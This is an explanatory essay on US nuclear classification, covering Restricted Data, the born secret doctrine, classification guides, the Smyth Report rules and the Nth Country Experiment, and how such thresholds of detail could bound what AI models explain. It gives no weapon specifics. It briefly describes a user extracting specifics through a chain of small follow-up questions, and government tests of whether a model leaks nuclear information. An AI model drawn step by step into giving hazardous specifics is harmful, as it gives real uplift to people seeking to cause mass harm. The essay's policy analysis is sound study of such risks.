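# Setting thresholds of detail for hazardous knowledge: nuclear classification practice and what AI models may explain

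## What a threshold of detail is

Nuclear classification is the system by which the United States government keeps certain information about nuclear weapons and materials secret. Since the 1950s, American practice has mostly been to allow open discussion of a subject while keeping its specifics secret. The people who run the system also have to settle who draws the line between the two. The Department of Energy, which now runs it, presumes that a general description of a production process for nuclear material, including its theory of operation, is unclassified, but that details of the critical steps or components are classified. Both presumptions are in *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, a part of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The abbreviations stand for three legal categories of nuclear secret, and the other two derive from RD, or Restricted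 Data.

A threshold of detail is the point at which an explanation becomes specific enough for an authority to withhold it. People may still say that something works and explain the general principles, but the values, designs and steps needed to make it work are above the threshold.

A bank vault is a harmless example. Someone might disclose that the vault has a time lock. They might explain the general principle, that a timer inside the door keeps it shut until a preset hour, even for someone with the right combination. They might name the model of lock on this door, or give the hours at which it is set to open.

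The bank gains by announcing that it has a time lock. Banks adopted time locks because gangs were kidnapping the people who knew the combination, and a robber has less reason to kidnap an employee if he knows that none of them can open the door at night. The general account of how the lock works is in any encyclopedia, and locksmiths and insurers need it. The model is a harder case. Knowing it isn't enough to open the lock, but it tells a burglar which manual to study, so the bank might keep it off its website without treating it as a grave secret. Outside the bank, the settings are useful to almost no one but a burglar. A sensible threshold therefore falls somewhere after the general account, and the bank has some choice about exactly where. Detail in this sense has little to do with length, since the settings fit on a slip of paper and the general account could fill a book.

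A locksmith and a burglar can learn from the same manual. Such knowledge is *dual use*, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses, so withholding it also deprives honest users. How much a given sentence would help the burglar is a separate question. The AI safety term for this help is *uplift*, the added ability to cause harm that a source gives someone, compared with what they could do without it. Uplift therefore depends on who is reading and when. An encyclopedia entry that would be news to a teenager teaches a master locksmith nothing, and the model of a building's lock is no longer worth hiding once the contractor who installed it has advertised the job.

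The Energy Department's rules come close to a test of uplift, though they don't use the word. According to the eCFR, the official deciding whether new information is secret considers whether it would significantly help a potential adversary develop or improve a nuclear weapon capability, and whether it would help terrorists. The official also considers whether the information is already so widely known, or so apparent to knowledgeable observers, that classifying it would damage the credibility of the whole program. This last consideration protects the program's reputation, but its effect is similar to that of an uplift test because it discourages officials from classifying what is already widely known. The official must also count the value of publication to public discussion, education and economic growth as a reason against classification.

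### Other limits on dangerous knowledge

Governments use several other controls alongside a threshold of detail, and it is easy to run them together.

One is a ban on a topic, under which the bank would forbid all talk of time locks, including the encyclopedia entry. US law allows something close to this for nuclear matters. According to the National Academies' *A Description of the Current System* (1995), the governing statute authorizes sealing off a whole area of science and engineering from public scrutiny. A topic ban needs less fine judgment than a threshold, but it blocks useful knowledge as well as dangerous knowledge, and people notice the ban. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the law and its practice, reports that articles about the atomic nucleus became so scarce in American journals in 1940 and 1941 that a Russian physicist concluded the United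 States had made the field secret.

A limit on who may know works differently, as when the head cashier has the vault's settings and the window clerk does not. In the nuclear system, a person needs a security clearance and must also show a "need to know" the particular information. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, applied this rule so strictly that scientists at one site often could not learn what another site was doing. The physicist Leo Szilard told the Senate in December 1945 that such restrictions had kept American scientists from a conclusion they should have reached in the autumn of 1940 and learned only in mid-1941, from British colleagues. Szilard was not a neutral witness, having resented the rules for years, but Quist also judges that they caused a significant delay in at least one instance.

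Other limits apply to materials and equipment rather than knowledge. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* required a license to manufacture equipment for using atomic energy, but exempted research on such equipment. A person could understand the subject thoroughly and still lack the materials and equipment to apply it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, testified in 1945 that obtaining the nuclear material had been the project's hardest task, harder than building the weapon afterwards. If that is right, much of the public's protection comes from controls on materials and equipment, and a threshold of detail only has to add to it.

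### From voluntary silence to Restricted Data

Physicists began nuclear secrecy themselves. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and laboratories in other countries soon confirmed the result publicly. From February 1939, Leo Szilard pressed colleagues to withhold further findings, at first without success. In June 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review papers on fission before publication. Sensitive papers went to a small circle of researchers, and journals were to print them later under their original dates so that the scientists kept their credit.

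One report that American scientists withheld in 1940 gave a measurement that pointed the way to a workable reactor. German physicists made a similar measurement, got it wrong, and spent the rest of the war on a less fruitful approach. Quist thinks the German program might have gone quite differently had they seen the American figure. Nobody can test that, but the case shows how a single value can matter when the general science is widely known.

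After the war Congress tried to write a threshold of detail into law. The first draft of what became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, left "basic scientific information" free and restricted "related technical information." Basic information included theoretical knowledge and results, but not the processes or techniques for achieving them. But a witness told the Senate committee that in his experience basic science and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion." Other testimony concerned dual use. Senator Edwin Johnson recalled that the scientists who appeared before the committee had agreed that nobody could separate the military uses of atomic energy from the peaceful ones.

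Congress gave up the distinction. The final Act put nearly everything into a new category, *Restricted Data*, and let a civilian Atomic Energy Commission remove whatever it judged publishable "without adversely affecting the common defense and security." Officials, not the law, would set the threshold, item by item, by deciding what to release. The Act instructed them to encourage the spread of scientific and technical information, though in 1946 Congress cared more about control.

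The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced the 1946 Act and still applies, kept the same scheme but made it more favorable to release. Restricted Data now covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of "special nuclear material" (a legal class of materials that weapons and reactors depend on) and on the use of that material to produce energy, except for data that officials have declassified or removed from the category. Officials could now declassify data if publishing it would not pose "undue risk," a test that leaves more room for judgment than the older wording. Congress also added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for sharing information, because it wanted private companies to build power reactors. Quist points out that this meant accepting some risk that countries receiving American reactors would use them to make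 weapons.

Restricted Data is legally unusual because it is *born secret*, or born classified. Information that fits the definition is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. No official has to mark it as classified, and the government need not own it or have paid for it. A private researcher can therefore lawfully produce Restricted Data but, without a clearance, have no right to possess it.

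The government has also applied the doctrine to the press. In March 1950 the Commission asked the magazine *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. It still covered the subject, which makes the case a plain example of a threshold of detail. The government has gone to court only once against a private party that refused to comply, when it sued *The Progressive* magazine in 1979.

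The "born secret" doctrine is less automatic in practice than its name suggests. Under the current definitions in the eCFR, new information that falls within Restricted Data is presumed classified until the Director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification makes an initial determination, so it stays secret if the government does nothing. The Director may not classify it if there is significant doubt about the need. For information from private sources, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must make the determination personally and in writing. Quist, looking at an earlier version of these rules, doubted that the statute gives officials this much discretion.

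### Ordinary classification and the three levels

Most other government information has the opposite default. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs national security information in general, and it was still the basis for official guidance in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office issued a notice on appeals (ISOO, 2026). Under the order, information is not secret until an authorized official decides that it is. The government must own, produce or control the information, which must also belong to a listed category, such as military plans or intelligence methods. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The official also sets a date or event for declassification, and no information may stay classified indefinitely. Restricted Data has no such limit, and documents that contain it are exempt from automatic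 declassification.

A small group of officials makes these first decisions, and most staff who mark documents apply them. Quist's broader study, *Security Classification of Information*, distinguishes *original* classification, the judgment that information needs protection when no existing guidance covers it, from *derivative* classification, the finding that a document contains information already judged secret. Staff apply original decisions to documents by using a classification guide, an official list of items with the status of each.

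Both systems use the same three levels. Top Secret applies where disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, and Secret where it could cause "serious damage." The standard for Confidential is "damage" in ordinary classification and "undue risk to the common defense and security" for Restricted Data. The levels grade harm rather than detail, although harm often increases with detail because an adversary can usually make more use of a more exact statement about a weapon. A broad statement can still be Top Secret if the fact alone is damaging enough, and even very detailed information about something harmless can be unclassified.

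### Why AI models raise the question again

Nuclear classification deals mostly with documents. A reviewer applies a classification guide to an existing text and decides what to remove before anyone else sees it. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, writes its explanation when a user asks, at whatever level of detail the user requests. The user can then keep asking for more exact versions. Someone might start by asking what a time lock is and, six questions later, learn the hours set on the lock at a particular bank branch, with no single question seeming like a big step. The company that runs the model usually cannot tell whether the user is a locksmith or a burglar.

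This weakens some of the other controls. A need-to-know rule is of little use when nobody knows who is asking. Licenses for materials still work, but developers don't control them. A developer could ban the topic, but that would turn away physics students and arms control analysts. Limiting detail is the obvious remaining option, and developers already train models to answer some dangerous questions only in general terms.

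The term "threshold" has another use in AI policy. A June 2026 White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to develop a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." That threshold sorts models by capability, whereas a threshold of detail sorts explanations, so even a very capable model could stay below it in every answer. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as an administrative precedent for classifying AI research, but the paper addresses what researchers may publish about AI, not what a finished model may explain about other subjects.

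In 2024, Axios reported that the AI company Anthropic and the federal government were testing whether a model would share sensitive nuclear information (*Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*). A presidential memorandum the month before had called for the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. Such settings are needed because testers cannot tell whether an answer reveals too much unless they know the threshold, and parts of the Energy Department's classification guide are classified.

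The law may already apply to what models write. *AI "Born Secret"?*, a post from Princeton's center for technology policy, argues that a model that gave instructions for a nuclear weapon might well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had assembled them entirely from public sources. The argument follows from the born secret doctrine, which applies regardless of who produced the information or how. Liability is less certain than the post suggests. The criminal provisions on disclosure in the 1946 Act required intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or at least reason to believe the data would be used that way. It is hard to say how a court would apply that test to a company that never saw its model's answer.

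## Which kinds of knowledge can be withheld at all

A government can keep information from people only if they have no other way to get it. *Protectability* is how well, and for how long, withholding information can keep it from people who want it. Protectability depends largely on where the information comes from.

The bank vault is again a harmless example. A manager chose the time lock's schedule, so a burglar can't work it out by study and has to steal it or persuade someone to tell him. The time a drill takes to get through the steel door is a fact of nature, and the burglar can measure it at home on similar steel. The lock's mechanism is an invention. A good engineer who had never seen it could probably build something that does the same job, but it might take years and the result might look quite different.

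Arvin Quist, who was a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee, sorts government secrets in much this way in *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, a chapter of *Security Classification of Information*. As far as he knows, the physicist L. N. Ridenour was the first to do so in any detail, in 1945. In February 1946, Ridenour told a Senate committee that if he thinks of a number and keeps it to himself, nobody can find out what it is. But if he keeps quiet about a physical quantity that bomb designers need, he is only telling them to "find it out for yourself, without my help."

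### Subjective, objective and technical information

*Subjective information* consists of human decisions and intentions, such as the date and place of an invasion. Outsiders cannot work it out for themselves. It is easy to steal because it is brief and anyone can understand it, but its owner can change the plan after learning of the theft. It can be kept completely secret, and it seldom has to stay secret for long, because the invasion reveals it. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997), which came from a panel that reviewed everything the department classified, calls such information "unconditionally protectable" as long as its holders strictly control it.

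The panel used *objective information* to mean facts of nature. Any competent scientist with the right equipment can find them, and everyone who does so correctly gets the same answer. A fact that is difficult to measure may stay secret for years, but its holder cannot choose when the secrecy ends. The panel thought some facts were much easier to keep secret than others. Hardly anyone can repeat a nuclear test, so its results may stay secret for a long time, even though others could in theory discover them. A breakthrough may also be easier to protect than the next step in an established line of research.

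*Technical information* covers the methods, processes and devices people use to turn facts of nature into products. The panel ranked it between the other two kinds in how well it can be protected. The life of a technical secret is hard to predict because there are usually several ways to do a technical job. One rival may search methodically for years, at great expense, without finding the method, while another happens on a different and cheaper one. The panel warned that estimates of how long discovery would take can therefore mislead officials. Quist treats technical information as a branch of objective information, because outsiders can work out both, but the panel's separate category is more useful for deciding what to withhold.

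The distinction between principle and specifics does not neatly separate knowledge that can be withheld from knowledge that cannot. A single measured value is highly specific, but it is a fact of nature that anyone with good enough instruments can find.

### The argument for withholding methods

The usual argument for withholding specifics is that other people will rediscover the facts of nature whatever the government does, but will take longer to work out the methods, and the time gained is worth having. Secrecy should therefore concentrate on methods and leave the science open.

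Scientists who had worked on the bomb held most of this view by 1946. According to Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, General Groves asked a committee under the physicist Richard Tolman in November 1945 to draft a release policy. Its members did not believe that concealing science could make the country safer in the long term. They thought close control might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but would weaken the country "disastrously" perhaps twenty years on. In August 1946, four senior scientists who oversaw the review of documents for release went further, telling Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information" and that trying to do so even for a year or two was bad for the country.

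The Manhattan Project had already devised a rough test of whether information could be kept secret. The test was used in screening the project's official history, the Smyth Report, which came out days after the bombing of Hiroshima. One way for an item to pass part of the screening was to show that about fifteen competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

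Half a century later, the Department of Energy's panel reached a similar position, writing that open communication of fundamental science "does not preclude classification of implementing technology." The panel also wrote that classification "may delay, but cannot prevent" a country from acquiring a first-generation nuclear weapon, though it can add significantly to the cost and time of developing more advanced ones.

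The premise about facts of nature has held up fairly well. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes a group of physicists in Pennsylvania who prepared seminars on the bomb from the prewar literature and the Smyth Report, though none of them was an expert in the subject. Shapin's *Loose Talk* (2021) recounts that many American scientists expected other countries to have the knowledge and resources for a bomb within about five years. The first Soviet test came after four. Soviet spies had helped, so the date doesn't by itself prove independent discovery, but Shapin thinks Soviet scientists were more than capable of managing without them.

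Still, others may not rediscover a fact in time, even if they are able to. German physicists got a crucial measurement wrong during the war, though they had the training and equipment to get it right. The scientists who advised Groves also had a professional interest in publishing. They were probably right that others would rediscover most facts within a decade, but their judgment was less reliable for a particular fact over two or three years, and a delay of that length can matter in a war.

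### Two designs from public sources

The claim that methods take longer is harder to test, because governments rarely ask outsiders to reinvent a secret method. The nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, did so in 1964. American analysts had begun to worry about the "Nth country," whichever state might next acquire the bomb, and the laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists without access to secrets could produce a credible weapon design.

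The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified records, has collected the government's releases on the Nth Country Experiment. Livermore began the experiment with two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. The physicists had little or no experience of nuclear physics, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). They could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid all classified information. Managers allowed them to communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions. They still needed security clearances because, under the born secret doctrine, any weapon design they produced would be classified immediately.

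The laboratory had planned on one year, but the work took about three years part-time and roughly three person-years of effort. Dobson and Selden completed a draft report in December 1966, and a "hypothetical test" of the design followed in April 1967. They didn't learn whether it could have worked until after their final briefing at Livermore. According to Dobson, James Frank, a veteran weapons designer there, told them it would have exploded with a force on the order of the Hiroshima bomb.

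Three person-years of work is little protection for what many people regarded as the central secret of the age. The experiment has limits, though. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, because the laboratory selected strictly and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Their report noted possible security leaks at the laboratory and in the open literature, so they may have had accidental help. The physicists also wrote that they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, the more powerful and complicated kind, without testing. This fits the 1997 panel's view that secrecy hinders advanced weapons more than first ones. The Energy Department still withholds the list of publications the three relied on, although every publication on it was public.

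The better-known case is much weaker evidence. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, wrote a paper on bomb design for an arms control seminar taught by Harold Feiveson and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Lange, in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, writes that Phillips found nearly everything important in public sources and guessed at one component. Dyson gave the paper an A, and the two men went to the press to publicize their point about the lack of secrets. Time adds that the government classified the paper, and describes its sources as entirely public, without mentioning a guess. People at Princeton argued for months over whether the design would work. Dyson's grade is weaker evidence that it would than a weapons laboratory's assessment would be, and if Phillips had to guess at a component, as Lange writes, he did not show that the public record was complete.

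Even a good paper design leaves out most of the work. It does not show that its author could obtain the nuclear material, make the parts accurately enough or survive assembling them. According to an appendix to the Livermore report, producing the material would be the major expense, with a typical estimate of $60 million for the plants, which would also need several hundred staff. Dobson and Selden had experts to tell them whether their design was right, but anyone working alone would have had no reliable way to know short of a test.

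### Skills that nobody has written down

Some of what a weapons programme needs may be *tacit knowledge*, which nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can, so it is hard to pass on in documents. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* takes this definition from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two researchers at the University of Edinburgh. The usual example is riding a bicycle, because most people who can ride could not say exactly how they do it, and nobody learns from a list of instructions.

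MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing nuclear weapons. If the experienced designers died without training successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented," and a later generation would have to repeat something like the original invention. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of the changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

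The main evidence in Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* is how badly attempts to copy the bomb went. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists set out to reproduce it with Stalin's full backing and needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain tried to copy the same bomb, which several of its scientists had helped to build, and also took longer than the Manhattan Project. According to the paper, both countries had to develop the practical skills for themselves. *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023) cites the historian Michael Gordin's related point that everyday Soviet building materials differed from American ones, so Soviet scientists had to establish the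 materials' properties precisely even in the few cases where they had the full American details.

The Soviet case is limited evidence because the country also had to build a nuclear industry in those four years, after a devastating war, and nobody can say how much of the time went on learning skills. Dennis offers a simpler comparison in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. When Livermore opened in 1952 as the second American weapons laboratory, its designers had all the written knowledge of the first, Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. Their choice to try new designs explains part of the failure, but unlike the Soviets, they already had a nuclear industry to rely on.

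Dennis nevertheless thinks that a shortage of tacit knowledge slows a programme rather than stopping it, causing more early failures and higher costs. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly concede that their research does not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly. The Nth Country Experiment also counts somewhat against them, since its physicists had never designed a weapon. But it does not address their point about building one, and Frank himself told audiences that passing on understanding was much harder than stealing blueprints.

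Another reply is that tacit knowledge does not stay tacit. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a technique for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Later, manufacturers built the skill into a machine that any laboratory could buy. Nature (2014) reports a similar argument from the British researchers James Revill and Catherine Jefferson. They think that electronic communication is making tacit knowledge in the life sciences explicit and so removing barriers to misuse.

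If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right about a technology, withholding its written methods achieves less than officials suppose, because most readers could not use them anyway. As machines take over the skilled work, written methods become a larger share of what a newcomer lacks, and the case for withholding them gets stronger. The extreme case is a computer virus, an example the historian Alex Wellerstein gave in an interview with D’Agostino (2021). The code of a virus is the finished weapon, so someone who obtains it does not need to build anything.

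### Delay, and the case for controlling materials

Nuclear weapons are near the other extreme, in Wellerstein's view. In *Restricted Data* (2021), his history of American nuclear secrecy, he argues that information was only one part of making a bomb, and seldom the part that decided the outcome. When states tried to get nuclear weapons, their success or failure usually did not depend on whether they had information that someone could write down. Politics, expense, treaties, allies, enemies and sabotage explain more. Even the Soviet Union, which had Fuchs's description, used it mainly to check and coordinate its own research. Shapin quotes Wellerstein as saying that if the United States dropped all its nuclear secrecy tomorrow, the world "would not measurably become more dangerous."

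That last claim goes further than the history supports. These states pursued their weapons while the nuclear powers were keeping their designs secret, so there is no case without secrecy to compare them with. It is also unknown how many governments never started because the task looked too hard.

Wellerstein himself told D'Agostino that the most charitable argument for secrecy, that it gives diplomacy more time, isn't crazy but is difficult to support with evidence. The length of the delay must depend on who is trying to build a weapon. The Department of Energy's panel noted that a leaked secret may still be worth keeping from less capable adversaries who missed the leak, and that less advanced countries may progress markedly more slowly if every advanced country withholds the same information. The delay also depends on what else is holding a programme up. A state can work on a design while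 it builds the plants to produce the material, so if the plants take longer, secrecy about the design may not delay the first weapon at all.

Delay also does harm. Wellerstein observes that releasing any one technical fact would usually bring a modest benefit, perhaps to some branch of physics, while in the worst case it would help a terrible regime, so waiting a few more years looks sensible every time. Together, these decisions have produced an excessive number of mostly unimportant secrets, which he thinks has discouraged the public from discussing nuclear policy at all.

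If materials are the main obstacle, a government might do better to guard those. American officials proposed this in 1946 in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a plan for international control of atomic energy that would eventually make secrecy about atomic information unnecessary. Wellerstein explains that people can easily pass on or hide facts and plans, but not thousands of tons of ore and the plants to process it. The National Security Archive still regards access to the material as the most significant barrier, although it finds the government's protection of design information hard to fault. Quist argues more narrowly in *Subjective and Objective Secrets* that secrecy cannot keep an adversary from acquiring industrial skills and strategic materials, which need other measures such as export controls.

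The plan failed because of mistrust in the early Cold War, and Congress wrote its law to control information instead. According to Shapin, the arrest of Fuchs in 1950 then convinced the security agencies that stolen ideas were the main danger.

Secrecy about methods is still needed when materials are controlled, because producing the material takes know-how. The argument from thousands of tons of ore depends on production plants being large and conspicuous. But during the 1950s and 1960s, several countries worked on a comparatively cheap and easily hidden production technology that could serve either power stations or weapons. The 1997 panel wanted most basic science left open, but held that any information that could materially assist a would-be nuclear state in producing the material "shall be classified."

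## How classification guides separate principles from specifics

Officials who agree that methods need more protection than science still have to decide whether to release a particular paragraph. In 1945, Richard Tolman and the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth needed rules for what Smyth could include in the Manhattan Project's official history, which he was writing.

### The rules for the Smyth Report

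General Groves commissioned the Smyth history partly because officials expected that releasing some information would make it easier to keep the most sensitive matters secret, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, an account from the Energy Department's technical information office (OSTI). In the foreword to Groves and Smyth (1945), Groves wrote that security ruled out telling the full story, but that he saw no reason to withhold the administrative history or the basic science.

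Quist reproduces the rules, which consist of three pairs of tests. On importance, an item passed if readers needed it for a reasonable understanding of the project, or if it was of true scientific interest and likely to help American scientists. On outside knowledge, it passed if competent scientists generally knew it already, or could deduce or guess it from what they knew and the news that the project had succeeded. On harm, it passed if it had no real bearing on producing bombs, or if a small team of scientists could rediscover it within a year.

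It is not clear how the three pairs of tests fit together. Quist writes that an item had to meet at least one test in each pair. But the list he prints has "and" between importance and outside knowledge, and "or" between outside knowledge and harm. Taken literally, an item that met an importance test needed to meet a test in only one of the other two pairs.

If scientists already knew a fact or could guess it, a small team could almost certainly find it within a year, so an item that passed the outside-knowledge test would nearly always pass the harm tests too. If an item had to pass both kinds of test, the harm tests excluded almost nothing, and Smyth could print only what outsiders knew or could work out. If passing either kind was enough, he could also print things that no outsider knew, as long as they had no real bearing on bombs or would not stay secret for long.

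The report's contents fit the looser reading better, because Groves published its administrative history even though outside scientists could hardly have deduced it. This is only an inference, and the "or" may be a slip. Quist took the list from an Army history that quotes a letter Groves sent Smyth on May 21, 1945, so settling the question would require checking the letter's wording.

On either reading, the tests of outside knowledge and harm mostly assess whether information can be protected, and they don't mention how specific it is. A separate exclusion limited the report's specifics by keeping out information on the actual construction of a bomb. Officials also made deep cuts elsewhere. Physics Today notes that the report barely mentioned the chemistry of one material central to the wartime work.

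People who knew the secrets disagreed about the Smyth Report. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, worried at first about publication, but estimated that the report would save another government no more than three months. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, considered it a serious, though authorized, breach of security. President Eisenhower later complained, with Smyth in the room, that it gave away "too many details, to no useful purpose."

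### From a list of topics to a hierarchy of guides

The Smyth rules covered a single book, but the project also had thousands of technical reports, many of which its scientists and contractors wanted to publish. Tolman's declassification committee, which began work in November 1945, therefore needed rules that other people could apply.

The committee began with reasons for and against releasing information. Quist lists eight reasons for release, most of them kinds of scientific or technical progress. The others were that people outside the project already largely knew the information or could easily get it through theory or minor experiments. The three reasons against release were harm to military security, to the American position in international discussions, and to patents. The committee considered adding "information that cannot be kept secret" to the reasons for release but decided it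 was not a proper criterion.

The committee then sorted topics into three classes: those officials could release at once, those they would hold until the international outlook allowed release, and those they would hold until the threat of atomic war had really receded. The Los Alamos physicist John Manley explained in *Secret science* (1950) that the committee considered the chemistry, physics, nuclear properties and technology of each sensitive substance separately. Most of the ordinary chemistry and physics went into the class for immediate release. Most of the nuclear properties had to wait, and all the technology went into the two withheld classes.

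This only roughly matches the distinction between principles and specifics. The nuclear properties are facts of nature, but the committee withheld many of them because they had a direct bearing on production or weapons.

The committee suggested using the sorted list as a guide but not giving everyone the whole list, because it outlined the entire project. The Army therefore issued separate guides for different parts of the work. OSTI counts four by the end of March 1946, and Quist names six in all. Every guide had the same list of topics for release and its own list of topics to withhold, and reviewers received only the guides they needed.

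Half a century later, the handful of guides had become a hierarchy. The Department of Energy's 1997 panel found more than 50 guides at headquarters and about 800 local ones. A policy guide at the top set general rules for the whole department. Below it, program guides covered work that involved several field offices or another agency. Local guides gave detailed directions for particular technical work, often at a single site, and the contractors running a site could write them, subject to approval. A change in national policy generally had to pass down through these levels before working practice changed.

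With so many guides, some conflicted. The panel found that production sites classified nearly everything about processing one material, while guides for civilian fusion research had essentially declassified many areas of the same work, so whether scientists were free to discuss the process could depend on which program paid for their research.

### What an entry says and who applies it

Many entries in a guide separate a fact from its details. In an example from the 1997 panel, the fact that American nuclear weapons have special features to prevent unauthorized use is unclassified, but most details of those features are classified, to deny adversaries "even hints" of how the layers of protection fit together.

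A guide for the bank vault might contain these entries:

| Information | Status |
|---|---|
| The fact that the vault has a time lock | Unclassified |
| How time locks work in general | Unclassified |
| The model of lock on this vault | Confidential |
| The hours at which this lock is set to open | Secret |

A senior bank official considered the risk of burglary once, when writing the table. A clerk checking the bank's annual report then mostly has to match its sentences to the rows. A guide thus lets hundreds of people apply one official's judgment about harm.

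The current federal rule, the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), requires the reviewers who apply classification guides to have training and expertise in the subject. They may work only in the areas they know, and they take refresher training every two years. They base each decision on an approved guide, an official bulletin or an existing document that shows the classification of each of its parts. The rule makes it easier to restrict a document than to release one. An ordinary reviewer can mark a document as classified or raise its level, but cannot declassify it without separate authority. Any document that might contain Restricted Data must also go to the Energy Department before publication. Quist writes that, under the department's regular procedures, two people had to review a document before it could be declassified.

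According to the 1997 panel's summary of the policy for weapons, "general concepts and principles of operation" are unclassified, while the details remain classified. Reviewers must still decide where a concept ends and a detail begins, and the panel's reports suggest some ways to tell.

One way to separate principles from specifics is to look at what the information allows people to do. The panel wanted to keep protecting "key features that enable practical or efficient use of a process" for producing nuclear material. A short remark might contain a key feature that a long technical explanation leaves out. The panel also wanted the department to publish unclassified definitions of the protected technologies so that outsiders could understand why they were secret.

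The panel proposed judging laboratory experiments by how closely the setup resembled a weapon. An experiment could be unclassified if its setup differed significantly from a weapon and its proportions did not reveal design information. The panel's rule for calculations applies where a guide leaves measurements unclassified in one range and classifies them in another. An analysis that uses the unclassified measurements to work out the classified ones is itself classified, even if it used no secret information.

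A reviewer also needs to know how much text to judge at once. The panel reported that the department generally classified an entire document at the level of its most sensitive part. Most other agencies marked each paragraph separately to show which were sensitive. The panel recommended doing the same for new nuclear documents, since one figure on the last page can otherwise keep a general explanation secret for decades. But marking parts separately doesn't help much when a document consists almost entirely of specifics. In 2018 the department exempted weapon blueprints and engineering and design documents from one of the procedures for requesting declassification, on the grounds that reviewing them part by part took a lot of work and released very little.

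### The presumptions and criteria in Part 1045

The 2018 rule, Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out how the Director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification decides whether new information is Restricted Data. Reviewers receive those decisions through the guides.

The Director starts with prohibitions. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They also may not withhold information that concerns only the environment or the health and safety of the public or workers.

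Next come twenty presumptions, six for secrecy and fourteen against. Several of them divide one subject by its level of detail:

- The fact that weapons have certain safety features is presumed unclassified, but their vulnerabilities to sabotage and unauthorized use are presumed classified.
- The general effects of nuclear weapons are open, but detailed designs and functional descriptions of the weapons are not, even for retired models.
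- Civilian power reactors are mostly open, but features found only in military reactors are not.
- The department's total stocks of nuclear material are open, provided that the totals do not reveal the size of the weapons stockpile.

Not all the presumptions work like this. Under the one for basic science, whole fields, including mathematics, medicine and theoretical physics, are presumed unclassified at any level of detail. All twenty presumptions are only starting points, because the rule defines "generally" as "as a rule, but not necessarily in every case." Anyone arguing for a different result should begin from the presumption.

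Last, the Director weighs seven criteria. They include how much an item would help adversaries or terrorists, how widely known it is, its value to the public, and whether publishing it would help others develop countermeasures to American weapons or would damage foreign relations. Savings to a government program and greater public acceptance of that program both count in favor of release. The rule gives the criteria no weights, so two careful officials could apply them and reach different answers.

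Officials cannot classify information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. The 1997 panel had advised nearly the opposite for weapons information, saying that when officials judge its usefulness to adversaries they should "err on the side of protection rather than disclosure." An official who follows that advice will less often have significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

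The 2018 revision also made the threshold harder for outsiders to check. The department dropped the requirement for a separate justification when departing from a presumption, reasoning that the Director would justify any exception while evaluating the criteria. It also removed examples of what belonged at each classification level, which it considered unnecessary, and an annual report that only one person had asked for since 1997. The lack of interest is a fair reason to end the report, but the examples took almost no effort to keep and gave outsiders some idea of what the levels meant in practice.

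Part 1045 might expire. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), issued in May, would have set an expiry date five years away unless the department extended it. The department withdrew that rule on July 9 after critical comments, but an identical proposal was still pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If Part 1045 lapsed, its presumptions of openness and its ban on classifying in cases of significant doubt would lapse too. Restricted Data would still be born secret under the Atomic Energy Act.

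### Publishing a less exact number

When the public has a good reason to want a number that officials want to keep secret, guides often allow officials to release a less precise version of it.

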